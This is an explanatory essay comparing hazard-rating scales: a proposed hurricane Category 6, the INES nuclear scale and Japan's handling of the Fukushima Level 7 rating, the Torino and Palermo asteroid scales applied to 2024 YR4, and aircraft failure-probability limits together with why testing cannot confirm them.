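Hurricane forecasters need wreckage less because a hurricane lasts for days and covers a large area. They can estimate its wind while it is still at sea, using aircraft, satellites and central pressure. They can therefore rank storms far above 157 mph, where Category 5 begins, which raises the question of whether the scale should also rank them.

In *The growing inadequacy of an open-ended Saffir–Simpson hurricane wind scale*, Wehner and Kossin (2024) explore a hypothetical Category 6 for winds above 192 mph. Five of the 197 storms that reached Category 5 between 1980 and 2021 would qualify, all in the last nine years of that period. They also calculated the strongest wind that the ocean and atmosphere could theoretically support each day. This limit was 2.6 times as likely to exceed 192 mph in 1999–2018 as in 1979–1998, an increase they attribute largely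 to human-caused warming.

Robert Simpson, who helped create the scale, had argued against a higher category because damage saturates. He thought a few seconds of wind above 155 mph would seriously rupture any building, however well engineered. Mann replies in *Cat 6 hurricanes have arrived* (2024) that this may once have been true, but builders in places such as southern Florida now design for Category 5 winds. If so, a category above 5 could distinguish storms that those buildings would survive from storms that would destroy them.

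Mann lists five storms above the new line, but four of them are barely over it, at 195 or 196 mph. The fifth, Hurricane Patricia, is listed at 216 mph. With the 10 percent margin that the National Hurricane Center attaches to its own estimates, only Patricia would clearly qualify. Older records are even less reliable. The uncorrected database has eight western Pacific storms above the line between 1955 and 1966, but Wehner and Kossin regard those wind speeds as too high because of the methods then in use.

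Like the existing categories, a Category 6 would be based only on wind. According to figures Wehner and Kossin cite, storm surge caused 49 percent of American deaths from tropical cyclones, flooding from rain caused 27 percent, and wind directly caused only 8 percent. They accept that a sixth category would not account for surge or rain, but they think it could raise awareness of how warming increases the danger.

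## Nuclear accidents: the seven levels of the international event scale

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) uses three kinds of evidence, only one of which can place an accident in the top level, whereas hurricane categories depend on wind speed alone. Experts developed the scale in 1990 for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. Accidents in the 1980s had attracted press attention around the world, and the two agencies wanted countries to describe such events consistently.

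The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) describes the scale as a way to tell the public promptly how much an event matters for safety. Events with no safety significance are rated Level 0, below the scale. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents, and Levels 4 to 7 are accidents, with Level 7 called a "major accident". Each level is designed to be about ten times as severe as the one before. The designers also wanted to clearly separate the 1986 Chernobyl accident, at Level 7, from smaller accidents. The 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania is therefore at Level 5, and an event that causes a single death from radiation is at Level 4.

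The IAEA intends INES only for communication. The agency tells governments not to base emergency measures on the levels, and it advises against using them to compare the safety of plants or countries.

### Three criteria with different ceilings

An assessor rates each event on three criteria and gives it the highest of the three results.

| Criterion | What it covers | Highest possible level |
|---|---|---|
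| People and the environment | Radiation doses, and radioactive material released | 7 |
| Barriers and controls inside the plant | Melted fuel or spilled material that stays on the site | 5 |
| Defence in depth | Safety measures that failed without causing harm | 3 |

One of the IAEA's worked examples, which closely matches Three Mile Island, shows why the second criterion exists. More than 10 percent of the reactor's fuel melted, but the containment held, and nobody off the site could have received more than 0.8 millisieverts, a small dose. The effect on people and the environment was too slight to justify a high level. The accident rates 5 because of the melted fuel, but without a criterion for damage inside the plant it would rate only 3, for defence in depth.

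Because INES caps ratings based on defence in depth at level 3, a near miss cannot rate higher, however close it came to disaster. The upper levels therefore mostly reflect what happened, and a regulator who wants to know how likely a catastrophe was needs another measure.

Radiation doses alone can raise an event to Level 6 if at least a few dozen people receive lethal doses, but Level 7 requires a release of radioactive material. The IAEA chose to rate the worst accidents by their releases because a quick evacuation can keep doses low even when a reactor has lost much of its contents, and a rating based on doses would then make the accident look minor. The release is closer to an earthquake's magnitude, and a dose is closer to its intensity.

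### Converting a release into a level

The becquerel, a unit of radioactivity, is one atomic decay per second, and a terabecquerel is a trillion becquerels. Some substances are far more harmful per terabecquerel than others, so the IAEA converts the amount of each into the amount of iodine-131 that would give people the same effective dose. It multiplies the figure for caesium-137 by 40, strontium-90 by 20 and plutonium-239 by 10,000. Noble gases, which disperse without building up in the body, count as effectively zero.

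Level 7 covers releases equivalent to "more than several tens of thousands" of terabecquerels of iodine-131. The wording is deliberately loose because early estimates are only approximate. The working boundaries suggested in a footnote are 50,000 terabecquerels for Level 7, 5,000 for Level 6 and 500 for Level 5.

The Japanese authorities applied this method to the Fukushima Daiichi power station, where the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 had disabled the emergency cooling. *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011), a release from Japan's industry ministry (METI), gives separate estimates by the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), then the regulator, and by the Nuclear Safety Commission, a government panel. The table shows both estimates in terabecquerels.

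| | NISA | Nuclear Safety Commission | Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iodine-131 | 130,000 | 150,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Caesium-137 | 6,100 | 12,000 | 85,000 |
| Caesium-137 × 40 | 244,000 | 480,000 | 3,400,000 |
| Total in iodine-131 equivalent | 374,000 | 630,000 | 5,200,000 |

NISA rounded its total to 370,000 terabecquerels, more than seven times the working threshold of 50,000. Caesium made up less than 5 percent of the radioactivity in NISA's estimate but nearly two-thirds of the converted total. The iodine alone exceeded the threshold, so the rating hardly depends on the multiplier.

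Both totals were estimates, because nobody could inspect the damaged cores and the plant's electrical power and instruments were only beginning to recover. NISA relied on an analysis of the reactors' condition by another government body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization. The commission calculated how much iodine and caesium must have escaped to produce the levels found by monitoring. Their caesium estimates differed by a factor of two, but both totals were well within Level 7, which is stronger evidence for that rating than either method would give alone.

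Later estimates were higher. The geophysicist David Smythe lists several in the appendix to Smythe (2011), including 770,000 terabecquerels from NISA in June 2011 and 1,592,000 from Andreas Stohl and colleagues that October. The October figure is more than four times NISA's first estimate, but the level stayed the same because the top tier is wide, which is an advantage when the evidence is poor.

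### A month of provisional ratings

Smythe notes that the Fukushima accident was first provisionally rated Level 4. On 18 March, NISA gave reactors 1, 2 and 3 separate Level 5 ratings for core damage, and gave reactor 4 a Level 3 rating because its used-fuel pool had lost cooling. On 12 April, it rated the three damaged reactors together as a single Level 7 event because of the total radioactive release, according to the IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011).

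The three criteria help explain the jump from 5 to 7. Core damage alone cannot raise an accident above Level 5, no matter how many reactors melt. To assign a higher level, NISA needed evidence about doses or an estimate of how much radioactive material had escaped. Rating the reactors together mattered less, because the estimated 374,000 terabecquerels, divided equally among three reactors, would still have put each at Level 7.

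Many people took the new rating as a sign that the authorities had been slow or secretive. *Japanese Officials on Defensive as Nuclear Alert Level Rises* (Bradsher, Tabuchi and Pollack, 2011) reported that computer models indicated very heavy emissions from 14 to 16 March, nearly a month before the new rating. Officials had to answer suspicions that they had held back information to avoid alarming the public. The Hiroshima Peace Media Center carried a complaint that the agency had "finally acknowledged" the severity of the accident. It also reported that in late March members of the Nuclear Safety Commission had told the government's chief spokesman, Yukio Edano, how severe they thought the accident was. Edano apologised to the residents of Fukushima, the Japanese people and the international community.

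Others worried that people would think the accident was getting worse. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan's *Comments on INES level 7 tentative estimation for Fukushima-Daiichi Accident* pointed out that conditions at the plant had not changed and that radiation around it was gradually falling. This was correct, but it does not excuse the delay. The IAEA asks for provisional ratings so that the public hears early, and a rough estimate was enough for this one, since NISA's could have been seven times too high without changing the level.

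On 11 April, the day before NISA announced Level 7, the government said it would extend evacuation to places more than 20 kilometres from the plant where people could receive over 20 millisieverts in a year. It based that decision on expected doses, in keeping with the IAEA's advice to keep INES separate from emergency planning. Because the rating did not determine who had to leave, the main harm from a late rating was probably to public trust.

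### Rating one's own accident

Each country rates its own accidents, according to Japan's Ministry of the Environment. Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) belonged to the industry ministry, so the government was rating an accident at a plant it regulated. AI developers similarly rate their own systems, as OpenAI does with its High and Critical capability levels.

National authorities have the best access to a damaged plant, which is a good reason to involve them, but they also have reasons to prefer a low rating. At Fukushima, NISA eventually chose the highest level, and a second government body published a larger estimate alongside NISA's. It is therefore hard to argue that the final level was too low, but the month NISA took to reach it is harder to defend. An outside panel with access to the monitoring data could have published an estimate earlier.

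The 12 April rating was also supposed to be temporary. NISA said an expert subcommittee would settle the official level after investigators had found the causes and confirmed measures to prevent a recurrence. A later edition of reference material from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, recent enough to include an incident from 2017, still describes the accident as "provisionally evaluated" at Level 7.

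### One level for Chernobyl and Fukushima

Chernobyl and Fukushima are the only accidents at Level 7, and Japanese officials immediately tried to distinguish them. NISA put the Fukushima release at about 10 percent of Chernobyl's. Edano said that Japan had avoided direct health risks, whereas Chernobyl had not (World Socialist Web Site [WSWS], 2011). World Nuclear News' *Fukushima moved to Level 7* attributed Chernobyl's greater effect on health partly to the suddenness of its release.

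A tenfold difference normally separates one INES level from the next. If the scale continued upward in the same steps, Level 8 would begin at 500,000 terabecquerels and Level 9 at 5 million. Chernobyl would be just inside Level 9. Fukushima would be a 7 by NISA's first estimate and an 8 by the commission's, so the two bodies would have announced different levels on the same day. Extra levels would distinguish the accidents better, but ratings would change whenever someone revised an estimate.

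Smythe proposed replacing the levels with a continuous number. In Smythe (2011), in *An objective nuclear accident magnitude scale*, he defines an accident's magnitude as

M = log₁₀(20R)

where R is the release to the air beyond the site, in terabecquerels of iodine-131 equivalent. Each extra point of magnitude means ten times the release. The factor of 20 lines the numbers up with INES. A release of 500 terabecquerels, at the top of Level 4, gives 20 × 500 = 10,000, or magnitude 4.0. Level 7 begins at magnitude 6.0 and covers everything above it.

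On Smythe's scale, Fukushima has a magnitude of 6.9 using NISA's first estimate and 7.5 using the October estimate, while Chernobyl has a magnitude of 8.0. Smythe regards easy correction as an advantage, and he is right for a record of past accidents, because a change from 6.9 to 7.5 is more informative than an INES rating that stays at 7. But his scale would not have produced an earlier rating, since it needs the same release estimate. It also leaves out meltdowns that stay within the containment, which INES handles fairly well.

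Smythe applied the formula to 33 accidents and found that four were far larger than the rest, with none between magnitudes 5.2 and 7.3. He concluded that accidents approaching magnitude 5 tend to escalate into catastrophes, and that one of magnitude 7 or more should happen every 12 to 15 years. His conclusions depend heavily on the release figures he chose. The IAEA's worked examples, which are slightly altered versions of real events, give very different values for two of the four.

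| Accident | INES level | Smythe's release (terabecquerels) | Smythe's magnitude | Magnitude from the IAEA's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 7 | 5,200,000 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 5 | 3,700,000 | 7.9 | Far below 3 |
| Fukushima, 2011 | 7 | 1,592,000 | 7.5 | – |
| Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 | 6 | 1,000,000 | 7.3 | 5.6 |

For Three Mile Island, Smythe raised the American regulator's figure from 10 million curies, an older unit, to 100 million because he thought the regulator had underreported the release. He converted curies directly into terabecquerels, as if everything that escaped had been iodine-131. Most of it was noble gas, which the IAEA multiplies by zero when converting releases to their iodine-131 equivalent. For Kyshtym, where a tank of nuclear waste exploded, he used a figure in the middle of a very wide range of estimates. The IAEA's example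 of such an explosion releases 1,000 terabecquerels of strontium and 13 of caesium, equivalent to about 20,500 terabecquerels of iodine-131.

Smythe considered whether the gap might be an error in the data. He thought this very unlikely because it would require cutting the magnitudes of Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Kyshtym by 1.0 to 1.6 points each. The IAEA's figures would cut Kyshtym by 1.7 and Three Mile Island by far more. Only Chernobyl and Fukushima would then remain above magnitude 6, and two accidents are too few to establish a separate class, so the pattern Smythe found is doubtful even though the formula is sound.

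### Measuring accidents by cost

In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) compared INES levels with the cost of accidents. They collected 174 events from 1946 to 2014 and estimated the damage from each in 2013 dollars, including property, clean-up, evacuation and $6 million for each death. They could find INES levels for only 72 of the events. Levels were available for 74 percent of the events in Western Europe but 20 percent of the events in North America.

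Damage rose by a factor of about 2.7 with each level, well short of the intended factor of ten. Accidents at Levels 3 and 4 had statistically indistinguishable costs. Accidents at the top of the scale cost much more than the trend predicted, and Fukushima would have needed a level of 10.6 to fit it. That figure isn't a corrected INES level. As Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge, the IAEA never defined the scale in terms of money, and an accident's cost depends on where it happens and how much land the government evacuates.

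They also recommend a continuous scale like Smythe's, and compare INES to the Mercalli earthquake scale, which they call antiquated and replaced by Richter's. But seismologists still use intensity scales alongside magnitude, and a nuclear magnitude scale would also need a separate measure of local doses, which Smythe proposes.

Like Smythe, Wheatley and colleagues found statistical signs that the largest releases form a separate class, which they call "dragon-kings". However, they used his magnitudes and tested only 15 accidents, including the same four. The result was barely significant by the usual standard (p = 0.04), so correcting the magnitudes for Three Mile Island and Kyshtym could easily make it non-significant.

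Their analysis of costs does not depend on those figures. Fukushima alone accounts for about 60 percent of the damage from all 174 events. For accidents since 1980, they estimate that the chance of exceeding a given cost falls roughly as that cost raised to the power −0.55, so the chance of exceeding ten times that cost is about 28 percent as high. Because the chance falls so slowly, the expected damage is infinite unless one assumes a maximum. If Fukushima is the worst possible accident, the expected loss is about $1.5 billion a year. If the worst would cost ten times as much, the expected loss is about $5.5 billion a year. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that much of the financial risk comes from differences within Level 7 that INES does not record.

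### The IAEA's position

Smythe calls INES a public relations tool and argues that the IAEA has a conflict of interest because its statute commits it to expanding nuclear power. The IAEA's manual describes INES as a tool for communicating with the media and the public, so the disagreement is mostly about how much the public should hear. To address late ratings, the IAEA says an authority should issue a provisional level based on whatever it knows, then explain any change. It also considers exact numbers inappropriate when early estimates are so rough.

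These are reasonable defences of broad levels, but they don't justify leaving out the release estimate. The IAEA's list of what to tell the public about an event at a nuclear plant includes whether there was a release, but not its size. NISA's announcement in April 2011 was better because it gave the level, the estimates behind it and the comparison with Chernobyl.

After Fukushima, nuclear experts quoted by Wheatley and colleagues thought the IAEA was very likely to revisit the scale. In October 2014 the agency published *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*, which gives further guidance on communicating events with INES. On an undated page, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the 2008 edition of the INES manual as the current version. That edition predates Fukushima, and its highest level is 7.

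## Asteroid impacts: the Torino and Palermo scales

Astronomers rate a possible asteroid impact years before it could happen, whereas regulators assign an INES level after an accident. The ratings combine the likelihood of a collision with the energy it would release, so the boundaries between levels are risk thresholds. The Torino scale, which is meant for the public, runs from 0 to 10, and its top three levels are reserved for collisions that are practically certain. No asteroid has been rated above 4.

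### From points of light to a probability

After a telescope detects a new asteroid, astronomers measure its position against the background stars. Each measurement has a small error, so after a few nights many slightly different orbits still fit the data. They project these orbits forward and look for any that hit the Earth. In the simplest method, the impact probability is the share of sampled orbits that end in a collision. *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts* (Chesley, Chodas and colleagues, 2002) warned that such probabilities could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, although the error was generally much smaller.

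The impact speed is easy to calculate because it follows from the orbit. The mass is harder, since most new asteroids are only dots of light. Astronomers estimate the diameter from brightness:

D = 1329 × 10^(−H/5) ÷ √p

Here D is the diameter in kilometres, H is the absolute magnitude (brightness corrected for distance, lower for brighter objects), and p is the albedo, the fraction of sunlight the surface reflects. Albedo matters because a small pale asteroid can look as bright as a large dark one.

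The asteroid 2024 YR4, which for a few weeks in 2025 seemed to have a small chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, had an absolute magnitude of about 23.8. Its width would be 37 metres if its albedo were 0.40 and 94 metres if it were 0.06. With the standard values that Chesley and colleagues recommend (an albedo of 0.154 and a density of 2.6 grams per cubic centimetre), it would be 59 metres wide and have a mass of about 280,000 tonnes. At an impact speed of 17 kilometres per second, it would release energy equivalent to about 9.5 megatons of TNT. The values they list for other asteroid types give energies from about 2.4 to 28 megatons.

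### Eleven levels on two axes

Richard Binzel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised the Torino scale, and a working group of the International Astronomical Union adopted it at a 1999 meeting in Turin (Torino in Italian). The scale is a chart with the probability of a collision on one axis and its energy on the other. Researchers have since modelled scales for other catastrophes on it.

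| Level | Colour and label | Chance of collision | Energy (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | White: no hazard | Effectively zero | Any (and all impacts below 1) |
| 1 | Green: normal | Under 1% | Over 1 |
| 2 | Yellow: meriting attention by astronomers | Under 1% | Over 100 |
| 3 | Yellow | 1–99% | 1–100 |
| 4 | Yellow | 1–99%, lower part | 100–100,000 |
| 5 | Orange: threatening | 1–99%, upper part | 100–100,000 |
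| 6 | Orange | Under 1% | Over 100,000 |
| 7 | Orange | 1–99% | Over 100,000 |
| 8 | Red: certain collision | 99% or more | 1–100 |
| 9 | Red | 99% or more | 100–100,000 |
| 10 | Red | 99% or more | Over 100,000 |

A sloping line on the chart separates levels that share a range in the table, so a larger asteroid reaches the higher level at a lower probability. For example, a 1,000-megaton asteroid moves from Level 4 to Level 5 at a probability of about 22 percent. *2024 YR4* (2026), a paper on searching old images for that asteroid, calls the scale "semi-arbitrary", which is a fair description of boundaries like this one.

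Any impact below 1 megaton is Level 0 on the Torino scale. The meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 would therefore have been Level 0 even if astronomers had detected it beforehand. It released about 0.5 megatons, damaged more than 7,200 buildings and injured over 1,500 people.

The red levels are for asteroids that astronomers are certain will hit. An asteroid that could end civilisation would therefore stay at Level 7 even with a 98 percent chance of impact. This is the reverse of precautionary assignment, and it means that a higher level does not always indicate greater danger. Chesley and colleagues calculate an impact's expected energy by multiplying its probability by its energy. Every Level 7 threat has an expected energy of at least 1,000 megatons, while no Level 8 impact exceeds 100. A government that ranked threats by level would therefore prioritise a Level 8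 impact over a Level 7 threat with greater expected energy. The written descriptions are a better guide, since the one for Level 7 already calls for international contingency planning.

### A second scale for specialists

Chesley and colleagues had other complaints about using the Torino scale for technical work. A collision 90 days away gets the same level as one 90 years away, and impacts more than a century ahead have no level at all. Two nearly identical threats can also fall on opposite sides of a boundary. They thought this simplicity suited the public, but proposed a continuous scale for specialists, which they named after Palermo:

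P = log₁₀[p ÷ (f × T)], where f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8)

In this formula, p is the impact probability, T is the number of years until the possible impact, and E is its energy in megatons. The background frequency, f, is the expected number of impacts per year with at least that energy. A value of 0 means the asteroid is as likely to hit as all others of its size or larger combined over the same period. A value of +1 means it is ten times as likely, and −2 a hundredth as likely.

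The impact probability for YR4 peaked at 3.1 percent on 18 February 2025, 7.84 years before the possible impact. For 9.5 megatons, f is 0.03 × 9.5^(−0.8), or about 0.00495 per year, which is about one impact every 200 years. Multiplying f by 7.84 years gives 0.0388. Dividing 0.031 by 0.0388 gives 0.80, and the base-10 logarithm of 0.80 is about −0.10.

The European Space Agency (ESA)'s *Newsletter February 2025* (2025) gives YR4 a Palermo value of −0.43 on 31 January, when the impact probability was around 1.5 percent. As a check, the calculation used here gives −0.42 for that date. The uncertainty in the asteroid's energy changes the result by more than this difference. Energies of 2.4 and 28 megatons would give peak Palermo values of −0.6 and +0.3, although the Torino level would be 3 in both cases.

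The background frequency may be a larger problem. Chesley and colleagues fitted it to a 1994 estimate that relied largely on craters on the Moon. *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025) gives an average of about 5,000 years between impacts of this size, while the formula gives 200. With the 5,000-year figure, YR4's peak risk would be about 20 times the background risk, and its Palermo value would be +1.3. Keeping the formula fixed lets astronomers compare asteroids across decades, but it probably makes small ones look less unusual than they are.

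ESA's list of the highest Palermo values shows how differently the two scales can rank the same asteroids.

| Asteroid | Possible impact | Torino level | Palermo value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apophis | 2029 | 4 | +1.07 |
| 2002 NT7 | 2019 | 1 | +0.18 |
| 1950 DA | 2880 | Not defined | +0.17 |
| 2004 VD17 | 2102 | 2 | −0.23 |
| 2024 YR4 (31 January 2025) | 2032 | 3 | −0.43 |

### 2024 YR4 reaches Level 3

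A survey telescope in Chile found YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach to the Earth. Borzych (2025) describes how it was first rated in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA. Three centres calculate impact probabilities: one at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, one at ESA, and NEODyS in Italy. All three initially put the chance of an impact on 22 December 2032 at about 0.05 percent. For a 9.5-megaton impact, Level 1 begins at almost exactly that probability. The two European centres' estimates were slightly above the threshold and NASA's was slightly below it, so the asteroid was briefly rated both Level 1 and Level 0.

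Radar might have settled the question early, but the one suitable radar still operating, at Goldstone in California, could have reached the asteroid only until about 29 December, before it had attracted much attention. The larger Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico had collapsed in 2020. Lance Benner, a radar specialist, told Borzych that observations from Arecibo would probably have returned YR4 to Level 0 soon after its discovery.

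The probability kept rising instead. An asteroid of this energy goes directly from Level 1 to Level 3 when its impact probability reaches 1 percent, because Level 2 requires more than 100 megatons. As the estimates approached 1 percent, the three centres compared their data. According to Farnocchia, they agreed that small differences were acceptable but that they should all cross 1 percent at the same time, which they did on 27 January. This avoided contradictory announcements, but it meant that the timing of the new level depended partly on coordination.

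The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) also uses the 1 percent threshold to issue warnings about objects wider than about 10 metres. On 29 January it sent its first such warning outside an exercise, and a United Nations office passed it to member states the next day. NASA alerted other American agencies, including those responsible for defence and emergency management. A separate group of space agencies considers planning a deflection mission when an asteroid is wider than 50 metres and has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth within 50 years. YR4 met these conditions on the best estimate of its size, but the group treated them as guidance and decided on 5 February to wait until about the end of April, when astronomers would have more data.

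By then only larger telescopes could see the fading asteroid, and moonlight interrupted observations from 9 to 15 February. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) describes the 3.1 percent peak on 18 February as the highest impact probability the agency had recorded for an object of this size or larger. That day ESA estimated 2.8 percent and NEODyS estimated 2.3 percent. NASA's figure fell to 1.5 percent the next day and to 0.28 percent the day after. On 24 February, IAWN (2025) reported a probability of 0.004 percent, and the asteroid was back at Level 0.

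The observations left a chance of about 4 percent that YR4 would hit the Moon instead, which could have endangered satellites. The Torino scale does not cover impacts on the Moon. In February 2026, astronomers observed YR4 again with the James Webb Space Telescope. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* predicts that the asteroid will pass 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, give or take 800.

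Apophis caused a similar alarm in December 2004, when its chance of hitting the Earth in 2029 reached 2.7 percent. It is about 335 metres wide, with roughly 170 times the volume of YR4, and it reached Level 4. That alarm lasted only a few days. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) recounts how astronomers found Apophis in images from before its discovery, and the longer arc of observations ruled out the impact. Astronomers searched old images for YR4 too, but the earliest useful one was from only two days before its discovery.

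### Why the probability rises before it collapses

Suppose that an asteroid's possible positions on the day of a close approach form a line about 1.3 million kilometres long, and that every point on the line is equally likely. The Earth is about 12,800 kilometres wide. If it lies on the line, it covers about 1 percent of it, so the impact probability is 1 percent. New observations then rule out two-thirds of the positions, leaving a line of about 430,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still on the line, it now covers 3 percent. Another set of observations shortens the line again, and this time the Earth is outside it. The probability drops to almost zero. (In real calculations, positions near the middle are more likely than those at the ends, so the fall is less abrupt.)

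The asteroid's path does not change as its estimated impact probability rises or falls. "Nature already has settled the question," Binzel told Felton (2025), in *Latest NASA Observations Make Asteroid 2024 YR4 The Most Dangerous*. If the asteroid were going to hit, the line of its possible positions would shrink around the Earth and the probability would climb towards 100 percent. Early on, a hit and a miss look the same. Simulations that Farnocchia presented on 4 February suggested that YR4's probability would probably fall below 0.1 percent, but in the worst case would exceed 20 percent.

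ESA (2025) told the public that the rise was "an expected result" of better knowledge of the orbit. This is reassuring and mostly correct, but the rise still meant that an impact had become more likely. If the calculations are sound, about 3 in 100 asteroids that reach 3 percent will hit, compared with 1 in 100 of those at 1 percent.

### How the public reads the levels

Critics said the first version of the Torino scale frightened people. Binzel accepted much of this complaint and told Rayl (2005), in *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System*, that the wording was mostly to blame. Level 1 had covered "events meriting careful monitoring". Astronomers understood this to mean that they should keep tracking the object, but the public thought scientists were worried.

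The revised wording, which astronomers publicised in 2005, describes Level 1 as a routine discovery with no unusual danger. The description of Levels 2 to 4 changed from "meriting concern" to "meriting attention by astronomers". At Levels 3 and 4, the new text adds that the public and officials should pay attention if the encounter is less than ten years away, as it was for YR4. It also says that further observations will most likely return the object to Level 0. The calculations behind the levels stayed the same.

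Dozens of astronomers contributed to the revision, but their agreement doesn't show that other people understand the new text as intended. Press coverage of YR4 offers some indirect evidence. Borzych found that most of it was factual, and that journalists often asked why the probability kept changing. One newspaper redrew a map of where the asteroid might land to include countries outside the original zone, and smaller papers copied the altered map. Borzych was working in the NASA office that had coordinated the response, so his favourable verdict is not independent.

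Some astronomers had argued that they should say nothing about possible collisions until they had more data. In 2002, a reporter found preliminary calculations for 2002 NT7 on a NASA website and announced that it was on course to hit the Earth. Further observations ruled out the impact within days. The International Astronomical Union's working group nevertheless favoured publishing predictions after a few days of checks. Binzel conceded that reporters would sometimes treat a cancelled warning as a mistake, but compared astronomers to hurricane forecasters, who also revise their predictions as data arrive. Openness seems the better policy, particularly because the observations are public and a secret warning would probably leak.

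After the YR4 alarm, Binzel pointed out to Live Science, in *'Just the tip of the iceberg'*, that the description of Level 3 already includes an expected fall to zero. The outcome fits that description, but it is only weak evidence that the estimated probabilities were accurate. The peak impact probabilities for Apophis and YR4 add up to less than 6 percent, so both asteroids would probably have missed even if the true chances had been several times higher.

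New telescopes are likely to make low ratings more common. Borzych cites a projection that two of them will find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current surveys. In *'That's impact probability zero folks!' Earth safe from 'city-killer' asteroid 2024 YR4*, Binzel says that low Torino levels will then be "not particularly newsworthy". About 60 asteroids had reached Level 1 by early 2025, and all later dropped to 0. People who get used to this may be slow to react to the first Level 5 rating.

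## Aircraft failures too rare to test

Astronomers can keep measuring an asteroid's orbit until they know whether it will hit, but aircraft engineers must estimate how likely a new airliner is to fail before it carries passengers. The worst failures are too rare for engineers to measure their likelihood in test flights.

Engineers start by listing failure conditions, which are the possible effects of one or more failures on the aircraft and the people in it. They sort these into severity classes, each with a maximum permitted probability. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says in its guidance circular *AC 25.1309-1* that the more severe the effects of a failure, the less likely it must be. The last column of the table comes from a separate industry standard for software, DO-178.

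| Severity class | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Crew may not cope, a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |

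These limits are risk thresholds, which some proposals would also use to define AI tiers. For the top class, the US rule for aircraft wiring, *Section 25.1709*, requires a low probability and also forbids any catastrophic condition that a single failure could cause, however unlikely that failure is. This gives some protection if the probability estimate is wrong.

### Where one in a billion comes from

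European guidance on the equivalent European rule traces the figure to the accident record. Serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes had been happening about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems accounted for about 10 percent of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which gave a limit of one in ten million for all system failures together. They then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

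(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion

The figure therefore expresses how much risk regulators would accept, and whether anyone could measure it did not enter the calculation.

The one-in-a-billion limit is also less extreme than it sounds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites an estimate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of having a given one-in-a-billion failure over a 30-year life. If each aircraft had 100 such failure conditions, all exactly at the limit, the fleet would average about ten catastrophes over the same period.

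The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised the underlying rule, whose criteria dated from 1970, without changing the one-in-a-billion standard. The main change concerns latent failures, which nobody detects when they happen. Suppose a backup valve fails silently once per 100,000 hours and mechanics inspect it every 10,000 hours. At any moment, about 5 percent of the fleet is flying with a failed backup. If the main valve fails once per 50 million hours, the chance of losing both is one in a billion per hour. This meets the standard, even though the aircraft with failed backups are a single failure away from catastrophe.

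Regulators could certify such an aircraft under the old rule. The new rule requires manufacturers to limit the likelihood of these two-failure combinations and makes the necessary inspections, previously industry practice, mandatory. It also applies the same criteria to most aircraft systems, so rules written for separate systems are less likely to leave a hazard uncovered. An advisory group recommended consistent criteria in 2010, and the European regulator adopted them in January 2020. The American rule took effect on 26 September 2024.

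### Why testing cannot confirm it

If a device fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing no failures in t hours is e^(−λt). A tester who has seen none can exclude, with 95 percent confidence, any rate that would make this chance less than 5 percent. Setting e^(−λt) to 0.05 gives

λ = ln(20) ÷ t ≈ 3 ÷ t

To show that the failure rate is below one per billion hours, a tester needs three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one unit, or 340 years on a thousand units, and the design must stay the same throughout.

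In 1993, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined the possible shortcuts in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a slightly stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. With ten copies on test, about the most they thought anyone could usually afford, the first failure would take about 114,000 years to appear. With 10,000 copies, it would take 114 years.

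Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar answer by calculating how confident a tester should be in a program. If the tester starts with no opinion about the program and it runs for t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours without one is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a 0.1 percent chance of lasting another million. A tester could be more confident only by starting with strong evidence from other sources, and most of their paper is a search for such evidence.

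Debugging is one candidate, since each repair should make a program more reliable, but the faults that remain rarely cause failures and so take longer to find. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini report that in some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

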